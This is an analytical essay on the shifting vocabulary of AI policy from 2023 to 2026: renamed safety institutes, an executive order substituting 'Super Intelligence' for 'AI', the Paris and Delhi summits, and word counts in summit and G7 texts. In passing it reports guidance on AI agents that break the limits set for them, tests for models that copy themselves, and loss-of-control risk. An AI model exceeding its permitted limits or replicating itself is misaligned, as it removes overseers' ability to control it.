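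Reporters and advocates who compared the tasks mostly found that little had changed. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described a move away from the term "safety" and towards rapid development, but said the body's main role was "more or less the same". It also noted that Trump had kept other parts of Biden's AI policy, including the use of federal land for data centres. The sentence about a continuing "core mission" in MacKenzie's post for Americans for Responsible Innovation came from the group's president, Brad Carson, who attributed the continuity to support from both parties and said lawmakers now had to give the centre enough resources and authority. The group added that NIST's work on evaluating frontier AI had begun under the first Trump administration, an argument likely to appeal to Republicans.

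Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, disagreed. They saw the old institute as committed to addressing long-term risk and to public accountability, and the new centre to speed and competitiveness. In their view, "safety" implies a broad duty to minimise harm, including catastrophic harm that may be years away. "Security" is easier to measure but may leave out much of that duty.

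The new mission may have come from a proposal that OpenAI sent to the White House in March 2025. The company wanted the government to reimagine the institute as a "single, efficient 'front door'" for industry, and in June Lutnick made the centre industry's "primary point of contact". But FedScoop listed this role among those that the centre inherited from the old institute. If that is correct, OpenAI was asking the government to expand a role the institute already had.

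Carvão and his co-authors also analysed 10,068 public comments on the Action Plan. Nearly 94 per cent of civil society respondents focused on the public interest, responsible AI and safety, while 41 per cent of submissions from the largest technology companies favoured faster development with fewer restraints. People who answer government consultations are seldom typical of the public, and these respondents were commenting on national AI policy as a whole. The figures support the complaint that the administration ignored many of the people who wrote to it, but they are less useful for working out what the centre would do.

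Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different parts of the texts. FedScoop and Carson looked at the staff's tasks, such as testing models and making agreements with companies, and most of these had survived. Carvão and colleagues looked at the purpose of the work, which had changed a good deal. Their claim that the change "codifies governing intent" is more speculative, particularly if officials were still considering a title containing "Safety" the week before.

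### Executive Order 14434

President Trump signed Executive Order 14434 on 29 September 2026, the same day he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on safety controls. According to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, agencies must replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. The executive branch also "will not acknowledge" the older terms "in any applicable setting", which the order does not define.

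Agencies need not rewrite earlier regulations, presidential actions, contracts, grants or other historical documents, and the order does not change statutes. So Trump's Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", can keep its title. The law firm Arnold & Porter advised its clients in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the new order imposes no duties on private parties and sets no penalty for using the old words.

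The reasons for this change had little to do with those Lutnick gave in 2025, when he presented the new centre as relief for innovators from censorship and regulation. Trump thought the word "artificial" undersold the technology. He told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September that it made AI "sound fake", according to MeriTalk, and he later compared the term to "fake news", as Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* reported. In the order he wrote that current systems far exceed what people envisioned when the field got its name. Hindustan Times said the change was also meant to improve the public's increasingly negative view of AI, a motive the order does not mention.

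Someone could support one change and oppose the other. A researcher who regretted the loss of "safety" in 2025 might welcome a president's insistence that the technology is "very powerful", because most arguments for caution start from that premise. An industry lobbyist might prefer the 2025 change and worry that "super intelligence" would alarm customers.

The order defines "Super Intelligence" as exactly the technologies that federal law already calls artificial intelligence, although Trump justified the order by pointing to frontier systems. The statute covers machine-based systems that, for objectives set by people, make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments, so it probably includes ordinary spam filters.

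The order does not explain the choice, but there is a strong practical reason for it. A legal analysis on Mondaq notes that contracts, grant programmes and reporting requirements rely on the statutory definition. Only Congress can change a statute. If Trump had limited "Super Intelligence" to the most capable models, agencies would have had no approved word for the rest, and contractors might not have known which rules still covered their products. An exact substitution lets officials change the word without changing anyone's legal obligations.

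The exact match may not last, because the order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to propose a legal definition that reflects the capabilities of today's frontier systems. He also had to assess whether it should modify, expand or replace the current definition of artificial intelligence. No report that he had delivered the proposal seems to have appeared by the deadline of 28 November 2026, but the order does not require him to publish it, so he may have sent it to the president privately. The order by itself makes no substantive change, but if Congress adopted a narrower definition, some existing laws on AI might stop applying to simpler systems.

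### The older meaning of "superintelligence"

Researchers had long used the word "superintelligence" for something that does not yet exist. Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) says the term usually refers to hypothetical machines that exceed human capabilities across a broad range of tasks. Business Today describes it as the stage after artificial general intelligence, which would match human abilities. Croxton's *'Super Intelligence'* (2026) described Trump as trying to rebrand AI with "an existing term of art".

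The two meanings conflicted almost immediately. On 23 September, a day after Trump's speech at the United Nations, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to prohibit "superintelligence", by which they meant one type of AI. Under the definition in Trump's order, their ban would also apply to spam filters.

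The term "AI safety" grew out of concern about machines of human or greater ability. An American official who wants to write about such machines now has to describe them at some length, because "super intelligence" officially refers to every AI system the government uses. The order doesn't forbid the subject, and a new legal definition might restore the distinction between such machines and other AI. Until then, a count of federal documents that mention "super intelligence" would be almost useless for measuring how often officials think about superintelligence in the older sense.

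### How agencies have applied the order

NIST's web page for the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists the six tasks of June 2025 in the same order and in nearly the same words. Officials have replaced "AI" with "SI" and inserted the centre's new name. The page still includes the limit to "demonstrable risks", with its three examples, and the duty to guard against foreign regulation.

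The current page differs from the 2025 text in two other ways. It says the centre will work on standards with "NIST staff", whereas the 2025 text named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which has its own AI programme. It also omits the final paragraph, which promised that the centre would continue to operate within NIST and would coordinate with other Commerce bureaus. Neither edit changes which risks the centre studies, and officials may have made both before the order. A promise to stay within NIST is also less necessary on NIST's own website than in a press release.

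The page seems to have been edited hastily to substitute the new terms. It still refers to the "Department of Defense", which the administration now calls the Department of War. Its link to the centre's research on cheating still has "AI" in the title, as the order allows for older documents. The second renaming left the centre's written mission almost unchanged, whereas the first, in 2025, came with a new mission.

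Elsewhere at NIST, officials posted a notice that they were updating their communications "as directed". NIST's general page on AI, which dates from 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017) and was last modified the day after Trump signed the order. The National Science Foundation, which funds university research, has a similar page titled *Super Intelligence*. On 24 November the centre asked for public comments on a draft called *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). In this field, "uplift" usually means the help a model gives someone with a task, such as making a weapon, beyond what they could manage without it. The centre was still working on a central question in the study of misuse after it adopted the new vocabulary.

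The armed forces adopted the term as well. On 23 October the Marine Corps told its personnel to use "Super Intelligence" in official writing. It also told them that the rules on security, privacy, procurement and responsible use would stay the same, according to The Vanguard USA. When the Pentagon renamed its AI office in November, Cameron Stanley, who leads it, called the new title "a clear signal" of the department's direction and spoke of moving "beyond experimental prototypes". However, UA.News' *Pentagon renames AI office the Superintelligence Office*, relaying Breaking Defense, reported that the office's mission had not changed. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* lists the visible changes as a logo, a web address and new social media accounts.

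### Trump's attempt to spread the term

Trump wanted people outside the government to use the new term too. On 8 October he posted that the White House considered anyone who said "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY", but he named no penalty. On 28 November, the day Kratsios's proposal was due, he complained that the Fox News host Shannon Bream kept saying "artificial", and said that Paul Atkins, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), would "soon be making that term mandatory". Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*, which quotes both posts, judged that the new term had failed to gain acceptance.

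The SEC regulates companies that sell shares to the public, and it has no obvious authority over the words television presenters use. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) explains that the agency might issue guidance or question companies that use the old term in their filings. A binding rule would probably require a formal process with a cost-benefit analysis, and companies could challenge it in court as compelled speech. Neither the White House nor the SEC immediately gave details of any plan.

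IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat* quotes critics, some of whom saw a threat to free speech. Billy Binion, a reporter for Reason magazine, compared the demand to the language policing that conservatives dislike in progressives. Adam Kinzinger, a former Republican congressman, said he would "immediately disregard" anything said by anyone who endorsed the term. Elon Musk was more accommodating and corrected himself from "AI" to "SI" at a White House event.

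## The Paris summit: the speeches, the statement and the refusals to sign

France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, days before Britain renamed its institute. Vice President JD Vance told the other leaders that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the closing statement. The French had set their priorities before Trump won his second election, and Britain and the United States seem to have had different objections to the statement. Some observers nevertheless treated these events as a single turn against safety. Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights a Shifting Policy Landscape* linked Vance's speech to the British renaming and called the shift a "demotion of safety concerns to an afterthought".

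### France's reasons for choosing "action"

According to *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (Pouget, 2024), by July 2024 the French government was giving less priority to the risks discussed at Bletchley Park. Pouget, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, found the clearest explanation for this in a report by the government's AI commission. Anne Bouverot, who co-chaired the commission, later organised the summit as President Macron's special envoy.

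The commission largely dismissed the risks of frontier AI as hype. It also suspected that governments were citing those risks to justify barriers that would keep the technology in the hands of the dominant companies, most of them American. An American order, for example, required computing providers to tell the US government when foreigners trained powerful models. The commission saw this as a way to slow AI development abroad and make economic espionage easier. Pouget pointed out that the United States had also imposed reporting duties on its own AI companies.

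France had a commercial interest in this view because it was home to Mistral, a start-up that builds frontier models. It had almost caused the EU's AI Act to fail by seeking weaker rules for powerful systems. Pouget expected the French message of openness to appeal to the many countries whose main worry was missing out on AI, but only if France could show that it was not just protecting its own companies. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* suggests that France did not convince everyone. The article criticized how close government and industry were in Paris and noted that a former French digital minister had cofounded Mistral.

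The organisers' public explanation was milder. In the French government's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, Bouverot promised to demystify AI "in a shift from science fiction to reality". Macron presented trusted AI as a continuation of the work at Bletchley Park and Seoul. The French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists three objectives: to give many people access to "independent, safe and reliable" AI, make AI less harmful to the environment, and make global AI governance effective and inclusive. Safety remained in the objectives as a quality of the AI people would use, but it was no longer the subject of the summit.

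### The place of safety on the programme

The organisers divided the work into five tracks: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. The trust track took over the subject of the earlier summits. The organisers called safety and security "central to trust" and planned work on cybersecurity, serious risks from malicious use, manipulated information and discrimination. They also planned to review the safety commitments that companies had already made. Their plan for the track does not mention systems that escape human control, which governments at Bletchley had listed among the risks of frontier models. Britain's institute, by contrast, kept loss of control and dropped discrimination when it changed its name.

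Critics thought the summit itself gave safety even less room than the plan had. The most detailed complaint is *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary by the AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh for RUSI, a British defence think tank. He wrote that the organisers had "excised" discussions of risk. Participants had to arrange their own sessions in hotels around Paris to present companies' safety frameworks and new security threats. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues had published about a week earlier, was discussed in a back room. A second RUSI article, *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, describes banners in the main hall that read "AI Science, not Science Fiction". It adds that the programme included no follow-up from the companies that had promised in Seoul to publish their frameworks in time for Paris.

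Safety had a minor place at the summit, much smaller than at Bletchley, though "excised" is probably too strong a word. In the University of York's *AI Action Summit shows safe AI is a global problem*, a participant recalls speaking on a panel about trust, governance and industry commitments in the Grand Palais, the summit's main venue. The *AI Action Summit Report* from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, discusses Bengio's report in some detail but calls it "somewhat out of kilter" with a summit where the preference was for "tools not rules". *France's AI Action Summit*, by Laura Caroli of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, attributes safety's minor place partly to the companies, many of which had kept the promises they made in Seoul but talked on stage about innovation and new products.

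Investment received far more attention. Macron announced commitments of more than €109 billion for AI in France. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, then announced €200 billion for Europe, with €150 billion pledged by more than 60 companies and investors and €50 billion to come from a Commission initiative. A partnership on public interest AI, in fields such as healthcare, had $400 million, according to the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*. Most of the large sums were promises of private money, some of which companies might have spent anyway, so they are a poor measure of governments' priorities. They do show what the hosts wanted the summit to be known for. France also invited more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, whereas Britain had limited its summit to about 100 people. The larger guest list helped to attract investors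 but, as CSIS noted, made agreement much harder.

### Vance's speech

Vance spoke on the second day. "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety", he began, according to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He said that this had been the title of the conference a couple of years earlier and that his own subject was "AI opportunity". His four points were that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", that governments should avoid excessive regulation, that AI must be free from ideological bias and censorship, and that it should create jobs for workers.

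One of his two arguments against regulation was that it would hold back growth. He credited America's lead to its open regulatory environment. He said AI could bring a new industrial revolution, comparing it to the steam engine, but warned that this would never happen if overregulation stopped innovators from taking risks. He gave the example of the EU's data protection law, which he said was so costly for small firms that some blocked European users.

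Vance's other argument was that those demanding regulation most aggressively were very often incumbents, the companies that already lead a market. He said that when an incumbent asks for safety rules, politicians should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. France's AI commission had made almost the same argument, except that it counted America's large companies as the incumbents. Vance and his hosts were therefore closer on this than reports of a clash suggest, although Macron defended the need for rules at the summit.

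The Oxford scholars Tasioulas, Cofone and Green replied in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance* that anyone who takes fair markets seriously must also ask whether a few powerful companies should dominate AI at all. Vance had once called for the break-up of Google, but they doubted that the Trump administration would act against large companies. Vance's reasoning also has a gap, because a rule can suit a large company and still protect the public, so the company's motives do not settle whether the danger is real. Governments can also limit safety rules to the most capable models, which the "startups and the grad students" Vance wanted to protect can seldom afford to train.

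In his most quoted line, Vance said the future of AI "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". The line came at the end of a passage about energy, in which he complained that friendly countries were losing their industry and driving reliable power off their grids. He said the future would be won by building power plants and chip factories. He was arguing more about electricity than about testing models, but he chose safety as the contrast when he could have made the point without mentioning it.

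He was much more willing to talk about security. He said authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their military intelligence, spread propaganda and watch their own people. The administration would block such efforts "full stop", protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse, and work with allies to keep adversaries from getting AI capabilities "that threaten all of our people".

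On censorship, Vance attacked the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. He said that protecting a child from a predator was different from stopping an adult from reading an opinion that the government considers misinformation. He also mocked image generators that had depicted George Washington as black. Lutnick's statement in June combined the same two themes.

Vance did not discuss the American AI Safety Institute or the dangers of American models. Towards the end of his speech, he acknowledged that some safety concerns remained, but he wanted governments to concentrate on the opportunity.

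Vance's speech is good evidence of what he thought his audiences would reward. He was speaking to investors and executives, to European governments that were considering stricter rules for American companies, and to his supporters at home. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) described the trip as a chance for him to project Trump's forceful style of diplomacy. He had far more reason to attack regulation than to praise careful testing. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, published by the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, welcomed the speech as a rejection of "risk-averse" European regulation, which suggests that he judged at least some of his audiences correctly. By February 2025, a leading Republican evidently saw more to gain from dismissing the phrase "AI safety" than from using it.

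Speeches are much weaker evidence of what officials will do. Lutnick kept the American institute's tests for dangerous capabilities, so anyone who predicted from Vance's speech that the institute would close or stop testing models would have been wrong. Speeches also don't reliably reveal private beliefs. During the summit week, Peter Kyle gave an enthusiastic talk in Paris about investment in British "AI Growth Zones". The University of York participant says the talk included a message on safety and assurance. Kyle gave his warning about loss of control in Munich at the end of the same week, and he is unlikely to have changed his mind in between.

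A speech can still influence officials, who have good reason to avoid a word that the vice president has mocked. This may partly explain why NIST reportedly dropped "AI safety" from its research agreements a month later, though Trump's directive against ideological bias is at least as likely a cause.

### The closing statement and the number of signatories

The leaders' "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet" listed six priorities: wider access to AI; AI that is open, inclusive, ethical and "safe, secure and trustworthy"; innovation without market concentration; good effects on work; sustainability; and international cooperation. Its signatories also launched an incubator for public interest AI and welcomed an observatory on the technology's energy use.

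In the one paragraph that deals with safety, the signatories agreed that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their part in this and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They promised to keep addressing risks to the integrity of information and working on transparency. They made no promises about testing frontier models, preventing the misuse of AI for weapons or cyber-attacks, or keeping AI systems under human control.

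Diplomats had finished the text before the summit began. The European Commission showed drafts of the non-binding statement to the EU's member states on 14, 21 and 31 January and submitted the final version on 4 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025). Every member state had approved the endorsement by the evening of 6 February, according to the Council's *End of written procedure* (2025). Vance spoke five days later, so his speech can't have shaped what they approved.

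Published counts of the signatories range from 57 to 64, partly because some writers counted only countries and others included organisations. The French presidency's list, attached to the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), has 73 numbered lines, which cover 57 countries (Estonia appears twice) and 15 organisations such as the United Nations, the OECD and the AI company Hugging Face. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) adds Cambodia and leaves out most of the organisations. It lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, a total of 60 signatories.

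This is the best-supported figure. Some press reports give "60 countries", probably by counting the EU and the African Union Commission as countries. Climate Action's *Leaders from government business and international organisations*, published on 13 February, gives 61 countries and the same two bodies. Some countries may have signed late, since the Deccan Chronicle's *AI Paris Summit launches platform to address digital divides* referred to "60 signatories so far".

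### Britain's refusal

The British government said it agreed with much of the declaration. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, a spokesperson said the government did not sign because the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". The government added that it had signed other agreements in Paris, including ones on sustainability and cybersecurity.

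The text supports both complaints. On governance, the signatories mostly acknowledged existing initiatives and reaffirmed plans for a dialogue and a scientific panel under the United Nations. They did not mention national security, and a footnote limits the statement to civil uses of AI. According to the footnote, the earlier summits took the same approach, so Britain had accepted this limit before. Even with that limit, governments at Bletchley had named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of particular concern.

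Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it difficult to identify anything in the statement that the government could disagree with. His remark is consistent with the official explanation, though he may not have intended it to be, because the government objected to what the statement left out.

Tasioulas and colleagues thought that Britain had refused to sign partly because it wanted to align itself with the United States and partly because it already preferred less precautionary regulation than the EU. Downing Street denied the first reason, and a spokesperson said, "This isn't about the US". Governments seldom admit to following an ally, so the denial is weak evidence. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the refusal, in part because it kept open opportunities to work with American partners.

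The official reason fits with what ministers did next, which was to put "security" in the institute's name. They may also have been following Washington, in which case the refusal is evidence about British diplomacy. If the spokesperson's account is right, ministers wanted the statement to deal more fully with serious dangers. They could have had either motive, or both, without losing interest in those dangers.

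### The American refusal

Reuters reported on the day that the United States gave no immediate reason for not signing, so its motives have to be inferred. CSIS relayed reports that the administration disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Ó hÉigeartaigh described the idea that the administration objected to inclusivity and diversity as widespread speculation.

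The speculation is plausible. The title contains the words "inclusive" and "sustainable", and the signatories also referred to gender equality and the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. The administration was removing similar language from its own documents. Vance did not mention the statement in his speech, but his demand for more power plants and his wish for American dominance would have been awkward to combine with promises to make AI sustainable and avoid market concentration.

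RUSI's commentary also cites a report in The Times that the United States had insisted that the statement not mention existential risk (the danger that AI could destroy humanity), the environmental impact of AI, or the United Nations. The published text discusses energy and the environment and refers to the United Nations several times, so the French did not meet the last two demands. They did leave out existential risk, but they would probably have done so without American pressure, since Bouverot had dismissed it as science fiction.

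The Times reported that the US administration wanted existential risk removed from the statement. If that is right, the demand is better evidence of American hostility to part of the safety agenda than the refusal to sign is, because the text the administration declined to sign did not mention existential risk.

### Why the refusals reveal little about safety

Some critics nevertheless treated the British refusal as a retreat from safety. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact told the BBC that it risked undercutting Britain's credibility as a leader in "safe, ethical and trustworthy AI innovation". The statement contains similar adjectives, but no test, deadline or duty attached to them.

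People with opposite views of AI risk agreed that signing would have done little for frontier safety. According to CSIS, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, urged countries not to sign because it thought the text vague and unambitious. MacCarthy (2025), who regards existential risk as a distraction, wanted Britain and the United States to sign. In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, he argued that their signatures could have "cemented the marginalization" of the subject. A government's decision on whether to sign therefore does not by itself show how worried it was about losing control of AI.

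Signing the statement is also weak evidence that a government was concerned about safety. It required very little of governments, and France signed even though it had moved the summit's focus away from AI safety, the subject of the Bletchley summit.

### A missed opportunity or a welcome correction

Bengio told Axios that the evidence of major risks required leaders to take them "much more seriously" and that the summit had missed the opportunity (*"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit*, 2025). Dario Amodei of Anthropic also called the summit a missed opportunity.

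Ó hÉigeartaigh gave the fullest argument for this view. The heads of the leading companies expected machines to match or exceed people at most cognitive tasks within a few years. He did not think governments had to believe them, but he thought it would be reckless to ignore the possibility, especially as systems were quickly passing tests designed to be difficult for them. He argued that if the leading nations raced each other, they might neglect safety and lose control of what they built. Other international bodies already dealt with fairness, access and the wider effects of AI. The summits begun at Bletchley were unusual because they brought governments and companies together to discuss extreme risks, and in his view France had turned the series into another general meeting.

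Arguably, this work doesn't need a summit. Rebecca Finlay, who leads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and civil society groups, told Axios that the right people were in Paris and were having the right conversations, even if the official results were not tangible. Her organisation is on the French list of signatories, so she was not neutral. But CSIS also found lively discussions of loss of control at the side events, with Bengio present at many of them. Ó hÉigeartaigh himself did not want the next summit, in India, to return to Bletchley's goals, because he thought it would confuse subjects that people understand better separately. He proposed a dedicated process for safety and security. However, researchers can exchange results at a side event but cannot commit their governments to anything there, and Bengio's complaint was about the leaders.

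Others approved of the change. Tasioulas and colleagues called it a "welcome shift" from the rhetoric of AI safety and existential threats to common concerns such as human rights, sustainability and the future of work. They too thought the summit had missed an opportunity, in their view the chance for democracies to agree on a shared approach to regulation. eTrade for all, a digital trade partnership led by the United Nations, published an article calling the summit a success because it had rebalanced the debate about risk.

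MacCarthy argued that politicians chose the term "AI safety" because they were embarrassed to endorse fears of human extinction but afraid to dismiss them. In his view, the term was vague enough to cover practical dangers, such as help with biological weapons, while also satisfying the people who feared extinction. But it always suggested machines out of control, and it made the British and American institutes seem focused on extinction when their staff were mostly testing for practical dangers. He thought dropping the term would let them get on with that work. He did not want governments to stop regulating AI, and he hoped they would not neglect bias.

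The Paris statement also neglected most of MacCarthy's own list of urgent risks, which weakens this argument. He named chemical and biological weapons, disinformation and cyber-attacks, but the signatories dealt only with disinformation. Moving away from existential risk did not by itself make them focus on practical dangers. Calling loss of control "speculative" has also become less convincing, since by October 2026 American agencies were publishing guidance on AI agents that break the limits set for them. Such incidents are far from human extinction, but they are a form of the problem that the French organisers left out of their plan for the trust track.

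MacCarthy and Ó hÉigeartaigh both wanted governments to keep testing the most advanced models. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the Trump administration might accept a narrow focus on these models, because it would not require broad regulation across society. The two disagreed about whether the tests should cover loss of control. The British institute's agenda is closer to Ó hÉigeartaigh's view on this.

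## Counting words in summit and G7 texts, 2023 to 2026

The Paris statement still contained a paragraph on safety. Four months later, the leaders of the Group of Seven (G7) industrialised democracies published a statement on AI that did not use the word "safety". The declaration from the next summit in the Bletchley series, held in New Delhi in February 2026, did not use it either. Counting words in such texts is an easy way to look for a trend, but the results depend heavily on which texts and words one counts.

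### The texts and the counting rules

The table below covers five texts: the Bletchley Declaration and the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), both published by the UK government; the Paris statement, which the Council of the European Union circulated to delegations on 7 February 2025; the Statement on AI for Prosperity that the leaders of the G7 (2025) issued in Canada; and the New Delhi declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026).

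The counts leave out titles, section headings, footnotes and lists of signatories, but include the names of summits and documents in the running text. Plurals and hyphenated compounds such as "risk-based" count, but "cybersecurity", "safeguards" and "innovative" do not. The counts include the AI adoption plan attached to the G7 leaders' statement, because the leaders published both in one document, but exclude the Seoul annex on safety science, which is a separate document.

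The figures in brackets are rates per 1,000 words. For example, "safety" occurs 12 times in the 1,135 words agreed at Bletchley, a rate of 10.6. The text lengths are approximate.

| Text | Words | "Safety" | "Safe" | "Secure" or "security" | "Risk" | "Innovation" | "Growth" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 1,135 | 12 (10.6) | 3 (2.6) | 1 (0.9) | 18 (15.9) | 2 (1.8) | 2 (1.8) |
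| Seoul, May 2024 | 680 | 8 (11.8) | 4 (5.9) | 2 (2.9) | 4 (5.9) | 3 (4.4) | 0 |
| Paris, February 2025 | 780 | 4 (5.1) | 2 (2.6) | 2 (2.6) | 1 (1.3) | 3 (3.8) | 1 (1.3) |
| G7, June 2025 | 1,800 | 0 | 1 (0.6) | 9 (5.0) | 1 (0.6) | 8 (4.4) | 5 (2.8) |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 890 | 0 | 0 | 3 (3.4) | 0 | 3 (3.4) | 1 (1.1) |

"Safety" was about as common in Seoul as at Bletchley, fell by more than half in Paris and then disappeared. "Risk" declined earlier. Its rate in Seoul was little more than a third of the Bletchley rate. The changes of government in London and Washington can't explain that drop, because Rishi Sunak's Conservatives still governed Britain and Joe Biden was still president of the United States at the time.

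The choice of text may explain some of it, however. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists three outcome documents. Ten countries and the European Union signed the leaders' declaration, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a statement the next day. Their statement has a section headed "Safety" near the start and calls for protection against "the full spectrum of AI risks". The annex to the leaders' declaration, the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), has safety in its title. The leaders may have written less about risk because their ministers were going to cover it.

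Whether names are counted also affects the result. Three of the eight uses of "safety" in the Seoul Declaration are in names, such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies made there. Only one of the 12 uses in the Bletchley Declaration is in a name, in a reference to future AI Safety Summits. Without names, the rate is 9.7 for Bletchley and 7.4 for Seoul, so use of the word seems to have started falling in 2024 after all. The fall from Seoul to Delhi is large enough to appear under any reasonable counting rule, but the difference between Bletchley and Seoul depends on the rule chosen.

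The rate of "innovation" rose between Bletchley and Seoul and has stayed between 3.4 and 4.4 since, so the word did not replace "safety" in 2025. "Security" became more common, but its single use at Bletchley was in "food security". Of its nine uses in the G7 statement, four describe AI that is secure, two refer to national security, and three concern jobs and energy. "Growth" occurs too rarely in most of the texts to show anything.

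### The G7 statement of 2025

In *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, an article in the legal and security publication Lawfare, Kraus (2025) correctly wrote that "safety" appears "exactly zero times" in the G7 statement. If the statement had used the word as often as the Bletchley text, relative to length, it would have contained about 19 uses. "Safe" appears once, in the name of a 2024 plan for AI in the workplace.

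Kraus also noted that the leaders were mainly concerned about electricity grids and about countries being left behind. They used the word "risk" only once, to refer to "exclusion from today's technological revolution". At Bletchley, governments had mostly used the word for harm that AI might cause.

The G7 leaders left out the word but did not abandon the group's earlier work. In 2023 its members had agreed on a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI, through talks called the Hiroshima AI Process. Kraus describes the code as heavily concerned with reducing risk, and it includes tests for models that might copy themselves. In 2025 the leaders referred to the process or its code five times, and promised to raise awareness of the system companies use to report how they follow the code. A search for "safety" alone would miss this modest promise, which the leaders presented mainly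 as a way to help small firms trust AI.

Kraus attributed the wider shift to several causes, including pressure from industry, competition between countries and AI's growing record of success, but he considered the Trump administration's influence the most important. Some Republicans regard "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policy, and Senator Ted Cruz had complained about "so-called 'safety' standards". Kraus thought foreign leaders who wanted calmer relations with Trump might hesitate to press for policies he disliked. If so, diplomats who needed an American signature had good reason to avoid the word "safety", even if they still cared about the subject. In that case, the counts are better evidence of what the US government would accept than of what the other six governments believed.

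Trump's influence cannot be the whole explanation, as Kraus acknowledges, because France turned against strict rules for general-purpose models in 2023. Trump was also president in 2018, when G7 leaders met in Charlevoix, Canada. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto counted 24 commitments on AI at that summit, classified 21 of them as dealing with risks, and described Trump as "fully on board". In 2025 the leaders made 47 commitments on AI, over a third of the summit's total, and the group concluded that they had deliberately moved the emphasis away from risks.

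Kraus, by contrast, included the Charlevoix summit in a period of "early enthusiasm" that generally focused on AI's benefits. The disagreement is partly about what to count. The group classed 21 of the 24 commitments as being about risk. Eight of the 24 promoted gender equality, so at least five of those eight must have been among the 21. The group was evidently using "risk" in a broad sense that includes unfairness to women. Counting commitments can reveal more than counting words, but reasonable people will disagree about what each commitment is about.

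### The Delhi summit

India chose "impact" as the theme of its summit, the first in the series held in a developing country. The organisers arranged the work under seven headings, called *chakras*: skills, social empowerment, trustworthy AI, energy efficiency, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth. Most of these concern the spread of AI and who benefits from it. The closest equivalent to the safety agenda was the declaration's section on "Secure and Trusted AI".

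In that section, the signatories called "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" the basis for trust and economic benefits. They recognised the importance of voluntary industry measures, technical solutions and security in AI systems. They also welcomed a "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and advice. They did not describe any danger these things were meant to prevent, or mention frontier models, biological weapons or loss of control.

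A commentary on the summit by the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) correctly states that the declaration uses neither "risk" nor "safety". The word "safe" is also missing. CEPA writes that the signatories agreed that "potential security aspects remain important", but they agreed only that it was important to understand those aspects better. CEPA also counts "some 91" endorsing countries. The official list has 89 endorsers: 87 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a United Nations agency. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gave 88 countries and organisations on 21 February, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91, so the total probably grew as governments joined late. CEPA seems to have counted the organisations as countries.

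Britain and the United States both endorsed the Delhi declaration, having refused to sign the Paris statement a year earlier. The British government had wanted the Paris text to deal more fully with national security, a subject that does not appear in the Delhi text. It may have endorsed the declaration because of the section on secure AI, or because the text imposed no obligations. Britain thus refused a text that used "safety" four times and accepted one that omitted the word, while its own institute was studying loss of control. This is a good reason not to treat a signature as a summary of a government's views.

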